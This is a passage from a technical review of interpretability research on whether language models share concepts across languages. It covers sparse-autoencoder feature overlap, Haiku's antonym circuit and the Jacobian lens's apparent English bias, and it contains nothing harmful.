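| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 62.1 / 58.2 | 60.4 / 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 60.9 / 57.0 | 71.6 / 73.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 52.2 / 54.4 | 73.2 / 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | 21.7 / 24.3 | 55.3 / 58.2 |

Multilingual text improved translation quality at these layers, but usually only slightly. In Llama, the English-only dictionary was better at producing the intended language. The experiment suggests that an English-only dictionary can still capture differences between languages, though it doesn't measure overlap.

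The same researchers found a much larger problem with Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Its features distinguished languages less well than the residual stream did, so a dictionary can make languages look more similar than they are in the model. They attribute this to English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs. Their own English-only dictionaries worked much better, so the text is unlikely to be the only cause.

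For safety features, the kind of text a dictionary is trained on may matter as much as the text's language. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text failed to capture a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction using only a few features, while SAEs trained on chat data did better. In Upadhyaya and Sikdar's experiments, 35% of the training text for the Llama and Qwen dictionaries was chat data, whereas the Gemma dictionaries came from a version of the model without instruction training. The dictionaries also ranged from about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma to about 115,000 for Qwen. Some of the differences between the three models may therefore come from their dictionaries.

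### The length of the list

Overlap also depends on how many features researchers keep. A feature that ranks fourth in Chinese and sixth in English counts as shared if the lists contain ten features but not if they contain five. Longer lists don't always raise the overlap, because they also bring in weaker features that may be specific to one language. The 50% for grammar and the 3% for English safety features in Llama come from lists of 32 and five features, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much more widely the model shares grammar features than safety features.

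The measured overlap also depends on how many languages have to share a feature. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as English "fire". For each language, they ranked Gemma-2-9B's features by how much more often each was active on the slang meaning than on the literal one, and kept the top 100. At layer 20 (48% of the depth), the three lists contained 250 different features, of which ten were on all three lists, 30 on two and 210 on only one. The overlap is 4% if a feature has to be on all three lists and 16% if it has to be on at least two, which is the rule Brinkmann and colleagues used to decide which features to remove.

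Even 4% is far more than chance would produce. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the labels for slang and literal meanings 10,000 times, the three lists had 0.74 features in common on average and never more than seven. They add that removing rarely active features before the ranking, instead of afterwards, would have changed which features were shared.

Kialy and colleagues steered the model with the average of the ten shared features' directions and had another model rate the formality of the output from 0 to 1. In six languages that had not been used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, average formality was 0.55 with the strongest formal steering and 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. About half of the shared features were closest to informal English words such as "dudes" and "vibes", which suggests some alignment with English. But when the researchers steered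 Russian text, the model used Russian slang such as "бомба" (literally "bomb") for a good film, rather than translating an English expression.

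## One circuit for three languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, combines shared features to produce an answer. They prompted it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, while language-specific features determined whether the answer was "large", "grand" or "大". The researchers then replaced each part of this mechanism in turn and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

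### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph starts from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. The attention heads stay as they are in the original model, and the researchers treat the pattern of which token attends to which as fixed for the prompt. They also fix the normalisation steps. The features then affect one another linearly. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$ on this prompt, its contribution to $t$ is

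$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions, and the feature becomes active if the sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose two earlier features contribute 3 and 2, a third contributes −1, and the threshold is 2.5. The total is 4, so the feature becomes active, and the graph records how much each earlier feature contributed.

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss. An error node can influence the answer, but the graph doesn't show where it comes from. Complete graphs are too large to read, so a pruning step removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles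 by hand.

With this method, Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs on some prompts but not how common it is.

### Operation, operand and language

The English prompt is 'The opposite of "small" is', followed by an opening quotation mark. The other two prompts are its French and Chinese equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the word "small") and an output language.

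The operand features are active in early layers at the token for "small", "petit" or "小", and respond to the idea of size. The operation features are active in the middle layers at the last token, just before the model predicts an opposite. Together, they activate features that promote words for "large". Features in the first few layers at the last token determine the output language. One responds to an opening quotation mark in French text, and another to the beginning of a French document. Language features like these help activate language-specific output features, such as one for "large" in Chinese.

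In the full French graph, the early layers combine the several tokens of "contraire" ("opposite") before the language-independent features for opposites become active. Another group of features predicts a word about size without specifying which one, but affects the answer less.

The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on a prompt without influencing the answer enough to survive pruning, so the three languages share more active features than influential ones. The researchers describe "very similar circuits", which is more accurate than saying that all three languages use a single identical circuit.

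Neither number measures the share of Haiku's features that are language-independent, because the researchers had already picked out these 27 as multilingual. They also made no comparison within one language, and rewording the English question might have changed the list of influential features nearly as much as translating it did. Ameisen and colleagues found something like this with 12 English prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, although we might have expected a single feature for saying "during". Dictionaries often split one general concept into several specific features, so the same mechanism can appear as different features in two languages. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

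### Replacing one part at a time

To test the graphs, the researchers changed Haiku's own activity. They suppressed one group of features and activated another from a different prompt:

| Part replaced | Where | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | last token, middle layers | antonym features replaced by synonym features | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | word for "small", early layers | size features replaced by heat features | an opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
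| Output language | last token, first few layers | one language's features replaced by another's | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but in the French and Chinese prompts the later layers turned them into suitable French and Chinese words. If the features had represented English words or an English-only procedure, we would expect them to fail there or produce English answers. This result is stronger evidence for shared components than 20 features being active on all three prompts, because it shows that the features affect the answer in each language.

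The experiment also goes further than transplanting whole hidden states between translation prompts, because the researchers were able to change the operation, the operand or the language without changing the other two.

A weakness of the experiment is that it needed a strong intervention. To get a synonym, the researchers made the synonym features six times as active as they had been on the English synonym prompt, although the answer changed at about four times the original activity. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they choose such strengths largely by trial and error. They suspect that high strengths are necessary because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest of the model still promotes the original answer. But a strength that never occurs naturally can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the examples that Grant and colleagues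 constructed.

The crossover point was at about four times the normal activity in all three languages. If the synonym features belonged mainly to English and only weakly affected French and Chinese, we would expect those languages to need a much stronger intervention. The similar crossover points suggest that the features have about the same influence in each language. A useful further test would be to take the synonym features from a Chinese prompt and activate them in the English one.

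Inside the model, replacing the antonym features made the features that promote "large" less active and left features earlier in the graph unchanged. Some of this agreement with the graph is automatic. During the intervention, the researchers hold the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at preset values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects of one feature on another within those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

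The antonym and synonym features have opposite effects on the answer, but their directions are not opposite. The directions they respond to all have positive inner products with one another, and even the most opposed pair of directions they write to the model has an inner product only slightly below zero. This may be because both groups respond to requests for a word related to another word. Measuring similarity alone would not reveal their opposite effects, so researchers also need interventions.

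### From "small" to "large"

The original graphs showed that antonym features caused features for "small" to lead to features for "large", but they left out the central step of how this happened. The antonym features work by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graphs treat as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues present this omission as a concrete example of a weakness in their method.

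Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap for the French prompt. An attention head calculates a score for how strongly one token position should attend to another. If $x_q$ is the hidden state at the position that attends, $x_k$ is the one it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned by the head, the score is

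$$S = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$$

A sparse autoencoder can write both hidden states as sums of feature directions. Apart from constant terms and reconstruction errors, the score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$S \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the other position, jointly contributes to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to the connections between features in the graph, so they could find the heads responsible for a step and then investigate why those heads attended where they did.

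A limited set of attention heads performed the step from "small" to "large". Where these heads attended depended partly on features for "opposite" at the attending position and features for adjectives at the attended position. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" ("little") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

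This result supports the antonym mechanism in two ways. Kamath and colleagues used a different kind of dictionary, trained on the residual stream instead of on feed-forward outputs, so the mechanism isn't just a product of the transcoder. They also only suppressed features, without adding any for synonyms, and the model still stopped giving the opposite. The model seems to rely on these features when it answers the French prompt normally, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads do this in English and Chinese. Gidi and colleagues found shared heads for verb endings in other models, which makes shared heads plausible here too, but antonyms may work differently.

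### Overlap at each depth

Beyond the antonym task, Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern in other simple prompts that shared no tokens across languages. To test how general this pattern is, they measured the overlap between paragraphs on many topics and a Claude model's French and Chinese translations of them, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared between languages. This fits the usual account of the layers' roles. It also fits the antonym circuit, whose language-specific features either detect the language in the first few layers or help choose the word at the end.

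In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), the same measure gave a similar profile in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and compared only the features active at the last token of each sentence. Serbian has two official-looking but equally ordinary ways of writing the same words, in Latin and Cyrillic letters, so Karne could change the script without changing anything else. The table shows the average overlap across all 62 layers:

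| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | everything | 0.13 |

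The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne's dictionaries had about 10 to 20 active features per token. If each sentence has 15, an overlap of 0.39 means that two sentences share about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The English paraphrases provide a within-language comparison, which the antonym experiment lacked. Rewording a sentence in the same language reduces the overlap to 0.63, so 1 is not a realistic standard for judging 0.39.

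Karne's results also qualify the claim that a feature is language-independent if it responds in many languages. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described a meaning. These features failed to respond to the Serbian translation up to four times as often as to an English paraphrase, and to Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as to Serbian in Latin script. The selection partly explains the gap between languages, because it required features to respond to English and Russian but didn't require them to respond to Serbian. It can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Lindsey and colleagues tested English, French and Chinese, which all have a lot of text online, so their results may not hold for languages with less.

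### Does sharing grow with scale?

Translations of the same paragraph activated more shared features in Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the two pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

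Higher overlap with Chinese is better evidence of shared meaning than higher overlap between English and French. English and French have many words and word fragments in common, such as "table" and "important", so a feature that responds only to spelling can be active on both an English paragraph and its French translation. This is much less likely with Chinese. The difference in script may not explain the smaller model's lower overlap with Chinese, though. In Gemma, changing Serbian from one script to the other had less effect than rewording an English sentence. Chinese also differs from English and French in vocabulary and grammar, and the smaller model may have learned it less well.

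The comparison has several problems as evidence about scale. It involves only two models, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's size. The smaller model is presumably the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. If so, the two differ in training as well as size, because Haiku was fine-tuned after pretraining and the 18-layer model wasn't. The mix of languages in the training text can also affect how much features overlap between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that overlap with English features rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text increased from 20% to 90%.

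Each model also has its own dictionary. The largest ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the two models differ in every respect they report:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
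| Type of training text | pretraining | pretraining and fine-tuning |

These differences could bias the comparison in either direction. Features tend to become more specific as a dictionary grows, which should reduce the measured overlap in Haiku and make the true difference larger than measured. But Haiku's dictionary also misses more of what the model computes. Rare concepts need a large dictionary to get their own features, so many of the missing features may be specific to one language. Leaving them out would increase the measured overlap in Haiku.

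The higher number of active features can also increase the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which is the baseline. Suppose the overlap between translations doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the baseline rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The overlap exceeds the baseline by 0.15 in both cases, so the doubling wouldn't be evidence that more meaning is shared. Lindsey and colleagues measured a baseline, but Anthropic's summary doesn't say whether "more than twice" takes it into account, or which languages and layers it refers to.

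A fairer test would measure overlap in several sizes of one model family, using dictionaries of similar quality. Karne repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.1-8B. The effects of script, language, wording and meaning followed the same general pattern in all of them. Shared features therefore aren't unique to large models, but we can't infer from the common pattern whether larger models share more.

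### Evidence that larger models separate languages

*Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, May 2025) seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Lim, Aji and Cohn compared three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) using multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. The reading questions were in 122 languages.

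They applied the logit lens to every fourth layer and compared the probability of the answers in the question's own language with that of their English translations:

$$R_\ell = \log \frac{p_\ell(\text{answers in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{answers in English})}$$

The ratio is positive when the hidden state is closer to the question's language and negative when it is closer to English. In Gemma's 2B and 9B models and the smallest Qwen model, the ratio fell below zero in the middle layers. In the 27B Gemma model, it was above zero from layer 22, about halfway through the model. The larger Qwen models also leaned more towards the question's language.

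Lim and colleagues then plotted the hidden states for 50 reading questions along the directions in which they varied most. In Gemma 9B, the states for most languages lay close together from layer 18 to layer 38 (43–90% of the depth). In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly between layers 14 and 26 (30–57%), and then each language formed a tighter cluster. The researchers conclude that small models work mainly in a shared space close to English, while large ones move into separate spaces for each language.

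The ratio compares English with the question's language, so it measures alignment with English rather than feature overlap. Lim and colleagues treat closeness to English as a sign that a model is using its shared space, but a model could share more concepts between languages while representing them further from English words. The ratio would then indicate less sharing even though feature overlap had increased. The logit lens can also exaggerate the role of English, as Bayazit and colleagues found, and the size of this error may vary between models.

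The plots are closer to a direct contradiction, because they compare the hidden states themselves. But they give most weight to whatever varies most, whereas overlap counts every active feature equally. If a French hidden state and its Chinese equivalent shared 100 features and each also had one very strong feature for its language, the overlap would be 100/102, or 0.98, but the plot could show two separate clusters. Making the two language features stronger would move the clusters further apart without changing the overlap. In multilingual BERT, for example, languages occupied different regions even though a simple shift could match up many translations.

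Both findings could therefore be true. A larger model might share more features across languages and also represent the language itself more strongly. Nobody has shown that this happens, because Lim and colleagues didn't measure features and Lindsey and colleagues didn't test Gemma or Qwen.

The answers these models gave fit Anthropic's interpretation less well. Anthropic suggests that shared concepts could let Claude learn something in one language and use it in another. If larger models share more and this helps them transfer knowledge, their answers should also become more consistent across languages. Lim and colleagues measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the possible answers to the same question in two languages. The larger models were more accurate, but not much more consistent given their size. Shared features may not be enough to make a fact learned in one language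 available in another.

Some evidence suggests that the shared space helps. In most cases, languages whose hidden states were further from English had less accurate and less consistent answers. The link between distance from English and consistency weakened with model size on some tests but not others. On the reading questions, the correlation was −0.4 in Qwen's 3B model and 0.0 in its 32B model, but on the common-sense questions it stayed at −0.9 in all three sizes.

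This correlation could arise because the models are weaker in some languages, so Lim and colleagues also tried steering. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the same questions in English and another language, then added this vector while the model answered new questions. Steering towards English made Gemma 2B more accurate and its answers more consistent with those it gave in English, while steering away from English made it less accurate. The method worked less well on larger models, and in Qwen 32B it could improve consistency while reducing accuracy. This supports the researchers' suggestion that larger models can retrieve more knowledge through a language's own representations and rely less on those closest to English.

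The evidence that larger models share more features across languages remains weak, because it comes from one pair of models with different training and different dictionaries. The evidence from Gemma and Qwen shows that larger models can rely less on English, but not that they share fewer features across languages.

### English as the default output

Wendler and colleagues had described shared concepts that lie closest to English, and Schut and colleagues had argued that models make their main decisions in an English-centred space. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether Haiku thinks in English and concluded that its middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, but English is the default output.

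They base the second part of this answer on how the features connect to the output. The multilingual features that promote "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. To produce "grand" or "大", the model relies more on an intermediate feature for saying "large" in that language. The concept can therefore be the same in all three languages even though the path to the English word is shorter.

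A feature that detects an opening quotation mark in English text promotes the English answer mainly by suppressing other features that would suppress that answer. Its direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English is weak and mixed. One of the suppressed features promotes "large" in French and other Romance languages and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English. Suppressing this feature makes the English word more likely, and the multilingual features already favour that word.

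Suppose, using invented numbers, that the multilingual features add 3 to the score for "large" and 1 to the score for "grand". In a French prompt, a French output feature adds 4 to "grand" and subtracts 2 from "large", so "grand" scores 5 and "large" scores 1. In an English prompt, the English quotation-mark feature keeps the French feature inactive, so the scores stay at 3 for "large" and 1 for "grand". English is the default in the sense that "large" scores higher without an equivalent English feature. Haiku's actual graph has many more connections, and some of the English ones are more complicated.

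This mechanism could also explain why the logit lens often shows English words in the middle layers of other models. If the multilingual features already point more towards "large" than "grand", and the French output features aren't active yet, the English word will rank higher even if the model hasn't translated "petit" into English. But the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of the later layers, also shows English words on the antonym task in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

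Anthropic describes Haiku's shared features as a possible universal "language of thought". The interventions support the idea that concepts and operations can be independent of the prompt's language. But "universal" doesn't mean that every language has equal access to them, since the connections to the output favour English. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a more even mixture of languages would have a default language. Zhong and colleagues' results from Japanese-trained models suggest that the training text can change which language is favoured, although their experiments used the logit lens and didn't trace the connections between features.

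## English word vectors inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) returns to the antonym task with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a different tool. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

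Later that year, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Readout Prism* that this kind of lens can show different words for the same hidden state, depending on the language of the text used to fit it. Their finding casts doubt on the English words the lens shows in the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why the answer changed.

### How the Jacobian lens works

While the logit lens compares a hidden state directly with the output tokens, the Jacobian lens measures what each direction in a middle layer leads to. A small change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, changes the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. The slopes of these changes form a matrix called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resembled the model's training data:

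$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix before applying the unembedding matrix. With vectors written as columns, the lens is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, leaving the tendency of a hidden state to make the model write a certain word, now or later, across many contexts.

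The lens also gives every token a direction of its own in the middle layers. If $u_w$ is the direction of token $w$ in the unembedding matrix, its lens vector is

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

A token ranks high when the hidden state lines up with its lens vector.

The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last layers and differ more in earlier ones. On a multilingual prompt that asks for an opposite, both show "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer. The tuned lens instead ranks the answer first, with "big" lower in the ranking in some layers. On a larger set of multilingual prompts, the Jacobian lens found the expected intermediate word considerably more often than the logit lens.

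### Swapping "big" for "long"

To test whether the later layers use these words, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two lens vectors in the hidden state. Let $a$ be the word to remove and $b$ the word to insert. The researchers find the amounts $c_a$ and $c_b$ for which $c_a v_a + c_b v_b$ comes closest to the hidden state $h$, then swap them. The new hidden state is

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_b)(v_b - v_a)$$

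If a hidden state contains 3 units of "big" and 0.5 units of "long", the swap removes 2.5 units of "big" and adds 2.5 units of "long". The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The prompt determines the size of the change, so the researchers did not need to pick an arbitrary strength, although they doubled the change in some experiments.

"Long" isn't the opposite of "small", so the swap in the Chinese prompt replaced the result itself rather than the word whose opposite Sonnet was computing. The later layers then produced the Chinese word for the new result. The experiment therefore tests only the last step of the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku, the step in which features for largeness lead to a word in the prompt's language.

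*MicroLens* (2026) reports a swap that affects the earlier step, though only in English. Asked for the opposite of "undue", the model answers "due". When the researchers swapped "undue" for "rural" at strength 4, it answered "urban". The swap worked at only three layers. Before them, the lens didn't yet show the word, and after them, later tokens already contained the information from it. For another pair of words, the swap failed at every layer.

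The Chinese result comes from a single prompt, and swaps often fail. Gurnee and colleagues also tested swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another experiment, which asked several questions about the same word, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers worked in none of 48.

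The lens vectors for "big" and 大 may also overlap, since the words are translations of each other, and swapping the English words could then directly change the amount of 大. The researchers checked for a similar overlap in the questions with an intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so the vector for "spider" didn't work merely by containing some of the answer "8". They don't report this check for the antonym prompt, where an overlap is more likely.

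Three features from a transcoder, a dictionary that imitates a feed-forward block, suggest how a concept becomes a French word. The direction that activates the first feature is close to words for water in several languages ("water", "água", "eau" and "aigua") and to common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The direction it adds to the residual stream promotes "eau" and word fragments beginning with "ea". The other two features do the same for love and "amour", and for game and "jeu". These features seem to combine a concept shared by several languages with evidence that the text is French. If the model stored each concept as an English word and then translated it, we would expect them to respond mainly to the English word.

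### A Spanish passage that the model calls French

The lens on the antonym prompt showed the word "Chinese" as well as words for concepts. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that Sonnet explicitly represents the language it should answer in. Another of their experiments shows that a language's name can be present without determining the output language.

They used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. Each came with several tasks, and the researchers swapped the name of the language for another at every token of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

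| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

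For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. The model still detected it, even though the swap had made the question's hidden states indicate French. Across all eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed on essentially every trial, and the last two hardly changed. The name of the language appeared under the lens about equally often in every task.

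The researchers distinguish flexible tasks, in which the question specifies how to use information, from automatic ones, such as continuing a text. They compare the lens vectors to the global workspace, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain has a small shared store of information that many processes can read. On this view, Sonnet uses the word "Spanish" to answer questions about Spanish but continues a Spanish text by other means.

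The swap covered only the question, so the passage's hidden states were unchanged, and Sonnet could have continued the text by reading its language directly from the passage. The contrast between the tasks still holds, because the passage was equally available when Sonnet named the wrong language. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the swap also covered the passage. The researchers also don't report swapping "Chinese" for another language in the antonym prompt, so we don't know whether that word helps determine the language of the answer.

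### A small part of the hidden state

The lens vectors behave like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers the lens gives mostly meaningless words, and in the last few layers it gives the next token. An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens also supports the lower boundary. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers filled the final position with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. The hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend in the early layers, but from about 38% of the depth it was close to one country or the other.

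Within this range, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. Together, they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Any claim about the language of these vectors therefore covers at most a tenth of the variance.

Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with the lens vectors and found that most features don't correspond to any small set of words. One such feature responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Not counting features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the SAE dictionary was closely aligned with the lens vectors.

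This small part still has a large effect on some tasks. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers calculated the direction of the intermediate concept without using the lens. Lens vectors could express about 10–15% of its variance. Swapping this part changed the answer on 61% of the questions, while swapping the rest changed it on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens vectors at their original amounts, so the rest of the direction worked mostly by changing those amounts in later layers.

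They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet's translations became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, but its ability to classify sentiment or recognise grammatical sentences hardly changed. Brinton and colleagues found a similar difference between translation and grammar when they disabled attention heads in other models. The removal is evidence that translation needs some of the information in the lens vectors, but not that this information is English.

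The lens also can't show a concept as a whole word unless that word is a single token. "Photosynthesis", for instance, appears only as the fragment "phot". This limit could favour English, because words in many other languages more often take several tokens. If the vocabulary has a token for "big" but none for its Finnish or Estonian equivalent, only the English word can appear. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds representations of longer expressions from Jacobian lens vectors. In tests on five models, swapping these representations promoted the intended answer in 28–60% of trials, depending on the model.

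### English and Chinese lenses for the same hidden state

The Jacobian lens depends on the text researchers average over. Gurnee and colleagues varied the amount of text and left out certain token positions, with little effect beyond the first few texts, but they don't report fitting a lens on a different language. For two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues fitted one lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then used both lenses to read the same hidden states from 80 prompts.

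One Chinese prompt gives Beijing as the capital of China, and Qwen has to supply the capital of the UK. From a single hidden state in Qwen, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. If we used only one of these lenses, we could conclude that Qwen was working in that lens's language.

For Ministral, the researchers fitted two lenses per language on different texts, which shows how much the result varies when the language stays the same. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses disagreed about the top token:

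| Lenses compared | 65% of depth | 76% | 82% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The language of the fitting text therefore matters far more than the choice of texts within a language. The disagreement is greatest at the earliest of the four layers. Gurnee and colleagues' range begins much earlier, at 38% of the depth, where the Jacobian lens has its main advantage over the logit lens. If the disagreement keeps growing in earlier layers, English words there are especially weak evidence that the model works in English.

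In Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of the prompts. Different scripts can't be the whole explanation, because English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in the two languages. Using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference to the rate of disagreement, but it reduced how often the two lenses suggested different languages overall. With 100 texts, the English lens showed mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters on 39 of the 80 prompts.

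Different top tokens can still have something in common. He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in the unembedding matrix, so that each token's direction becomes a sum of a few features:

$$u_w \approx \mu + \sum_i z_{w,i}\,d_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average token direction, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_{w,i}$ is the amount of that feature in token $w$. The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to a token's score. In the example above, the same feature contributed most to "London" and "伦敦".

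When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the largest contribution often came from the same feature (60–61% of cases for Ministral and 44% for Qwen). Across all features, the contributions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98–0.99 between Ministral lenses in the same language and less than 0.10 between unrelated concepts. The two lenses therefore often seem to detect the same meaning and name it in different languages. However, these features come from the output tokens, so they show what the readings have in common, not necessarily what the model uses in its middle layers.

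A study that fits every lens on the same text can't detect this problem. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), for example, repeats the workspace tests on models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, but fits all its lenses on the same 1,000 prompts.

### Does the swap answer the objection?

What follows is an argument, not a finding of either paper. Suppose that a model's middle layers have a single direction for largeness, which makes it write "big" in English text and 大 in Chinese text. Suppose also that a share $q$ of the fitting text is Chinese and the rest is English. The averaged Jacobian is then

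$$J = (1-q)\,J_{\text{English}} + q\,J_{\text{Chinese}}$$

Suppose the direction raises the score of "big" by one unit in English text and the score of 大 by one unit in Chinese text, with no other effect on either score. If a fraction $q$ of the text used to fit the lens is Chinese and the rest is English, the lens gives "big" a score of $1-q$ and 大 a score of $q$. For the same model, a lens fitted on 90% English text gives 0.9 and 0.1, and one fitted on 90% Chinese text gives 0.1 and 0.9. A concept that belongs to no language would therefore appear as "big" under a lens fitted mostly on English.

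The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, yet it also showed "big" or "large", so the Jacobian lens's fitting text can't account for all of the English. This is some evidence that Sonnet's concept of largeness is aligned with English, but it is limited because Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens can exaggerate English too. The Jacobian lens doesn't show only English words. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic, the lens's top words included "fake", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake".

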